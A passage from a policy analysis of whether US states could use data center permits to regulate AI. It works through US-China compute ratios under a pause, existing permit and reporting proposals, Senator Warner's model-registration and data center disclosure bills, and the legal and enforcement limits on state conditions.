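Going by Lacalle's own figures, the danger seems to depend on how long the pause lasts. About 72% of the AI computing acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. China's government reports that its AI computing grew 146% in a year. If that growth rate continued while the United States added nothing, the ratio would fall to about 3 to 1 after one year, and China would catch up after about 26 months.

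A state pause would have a much smaller effect. If US computing grew 2.2-fold instead of 2.5-fold in one year, the ratio would be 6.4 to 1 instead of 7.3 to 1. These calculations are crude because the two countries may measure computing differently, but they show why the argument applies much more strongly to an open-ended national pause than to a year's delay in New York.

Lacalle also says that China's main constraint is access to advanced chips. The national bill would tighten that constraint by banning exports, so China might not be able to keep growing at 146% a year. But Chinese companies are trying to make better chips, and a long pause would give them time. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's site at Horinger is only about 7% as large as the biggest US site, which is one sign of how far these companies have to go.

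### Could a permit require safer AI?

A state could try to make permits more relevant to AI by attaching conditions about the computing itself. For example, it could require a data center's owner to report large training runs, protect AI models from theft, or tell the state about serious security incidents. No state appears to have adopted such a condition, and the main proposals for data center permits don't include one.

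The AI Now Institute's toolkit contains some of the most detailed proposals for permit conditions. Local governments would require monthly reports on water and electricity use, limit noise and demand good local jobs. They could fine a data center or revoke its permit for violations. The toolkit also has a chapter on protecting people from AI, but its local recommendations mostly concern surveillance, automated pricing and governments' own use of the technology. It does not propose making a data center's permit depend on the safety of its models.

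Pennsylvania offers a faster and more predictable permit process to developers that accept extra financial, environmental and community obligations. Those that refuse can still apply, but the state won't begin reviewing their applications until they have local approval and any water permits they need, according to Data Center Frontier's *How States Are Rewriting the Rules for Data Center Growth*. They also can't claim a sales tax exemption on equipment.

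Reporting bills have a similar focus. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes state proposals to collect data on water and energy. In Congress, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán have proposed requiring annual environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

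Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed separate bills on AI models and data centers in July 2026. The first would require developers of the most advanced models to register them and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. The government could test a model but not block it. The second would require data centers of 25 MW or more to disclose their water use, electricity use and backup power. According to King & Spalding, states could choose to enforce these disclosures but would have no role in testing the models.

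This division makes sense because the developer knows what a model can do and the data center's owner may not. The Abilene campus in Texas, for example, is due to house computing for both OpenAI and Microsoft. If a state wanted information about their training runs, it would have to require the owner to collect it from each tenant. A company could also train a model across sites in several states, and no single state would see the whole project.

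State agencies may also lack the legal power to impose such conditions. An air permit can limit emissions from backup generators, but a court might strike down a requirement in that permit to protect an AI model from theft, because it has nothing to do with air quality. A legislature could avoid this problem by creating a separate license for large AI data centers, though Congress could still override the license by reserving AI safety regulation for the federal government.

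Penalties would be another difficulty. Revoking the permit of a 1 GW data center could cost its users billions of dollars, so a state would hesitate to do it over a missing report. Fines might be too small. Warner's data center bill caps them at $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which is about two days of revenue for a site earning $6 billion a year.

States would have the best chance of enforcing conditions that an inspector can check at the building, such as the number and type of chips, the names of the companies using them, and physical security. An inspector could check whether the reported number of chips roughly matched the site's power use. This would help a government find out who has enough computing power to train an advanced model, one of the uses that Sastry and colleagues describe, but it would not show whether the model was safe.

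A state could offer faster permits to developers that accept these conditions, as Pennsylvania does with its environmental and financial terms. Many AI companies would probably accept, since reporting their chips would cost them far less than waiting another year. A developer that had agreed to the conditions would also have less reason to challenge them in court.
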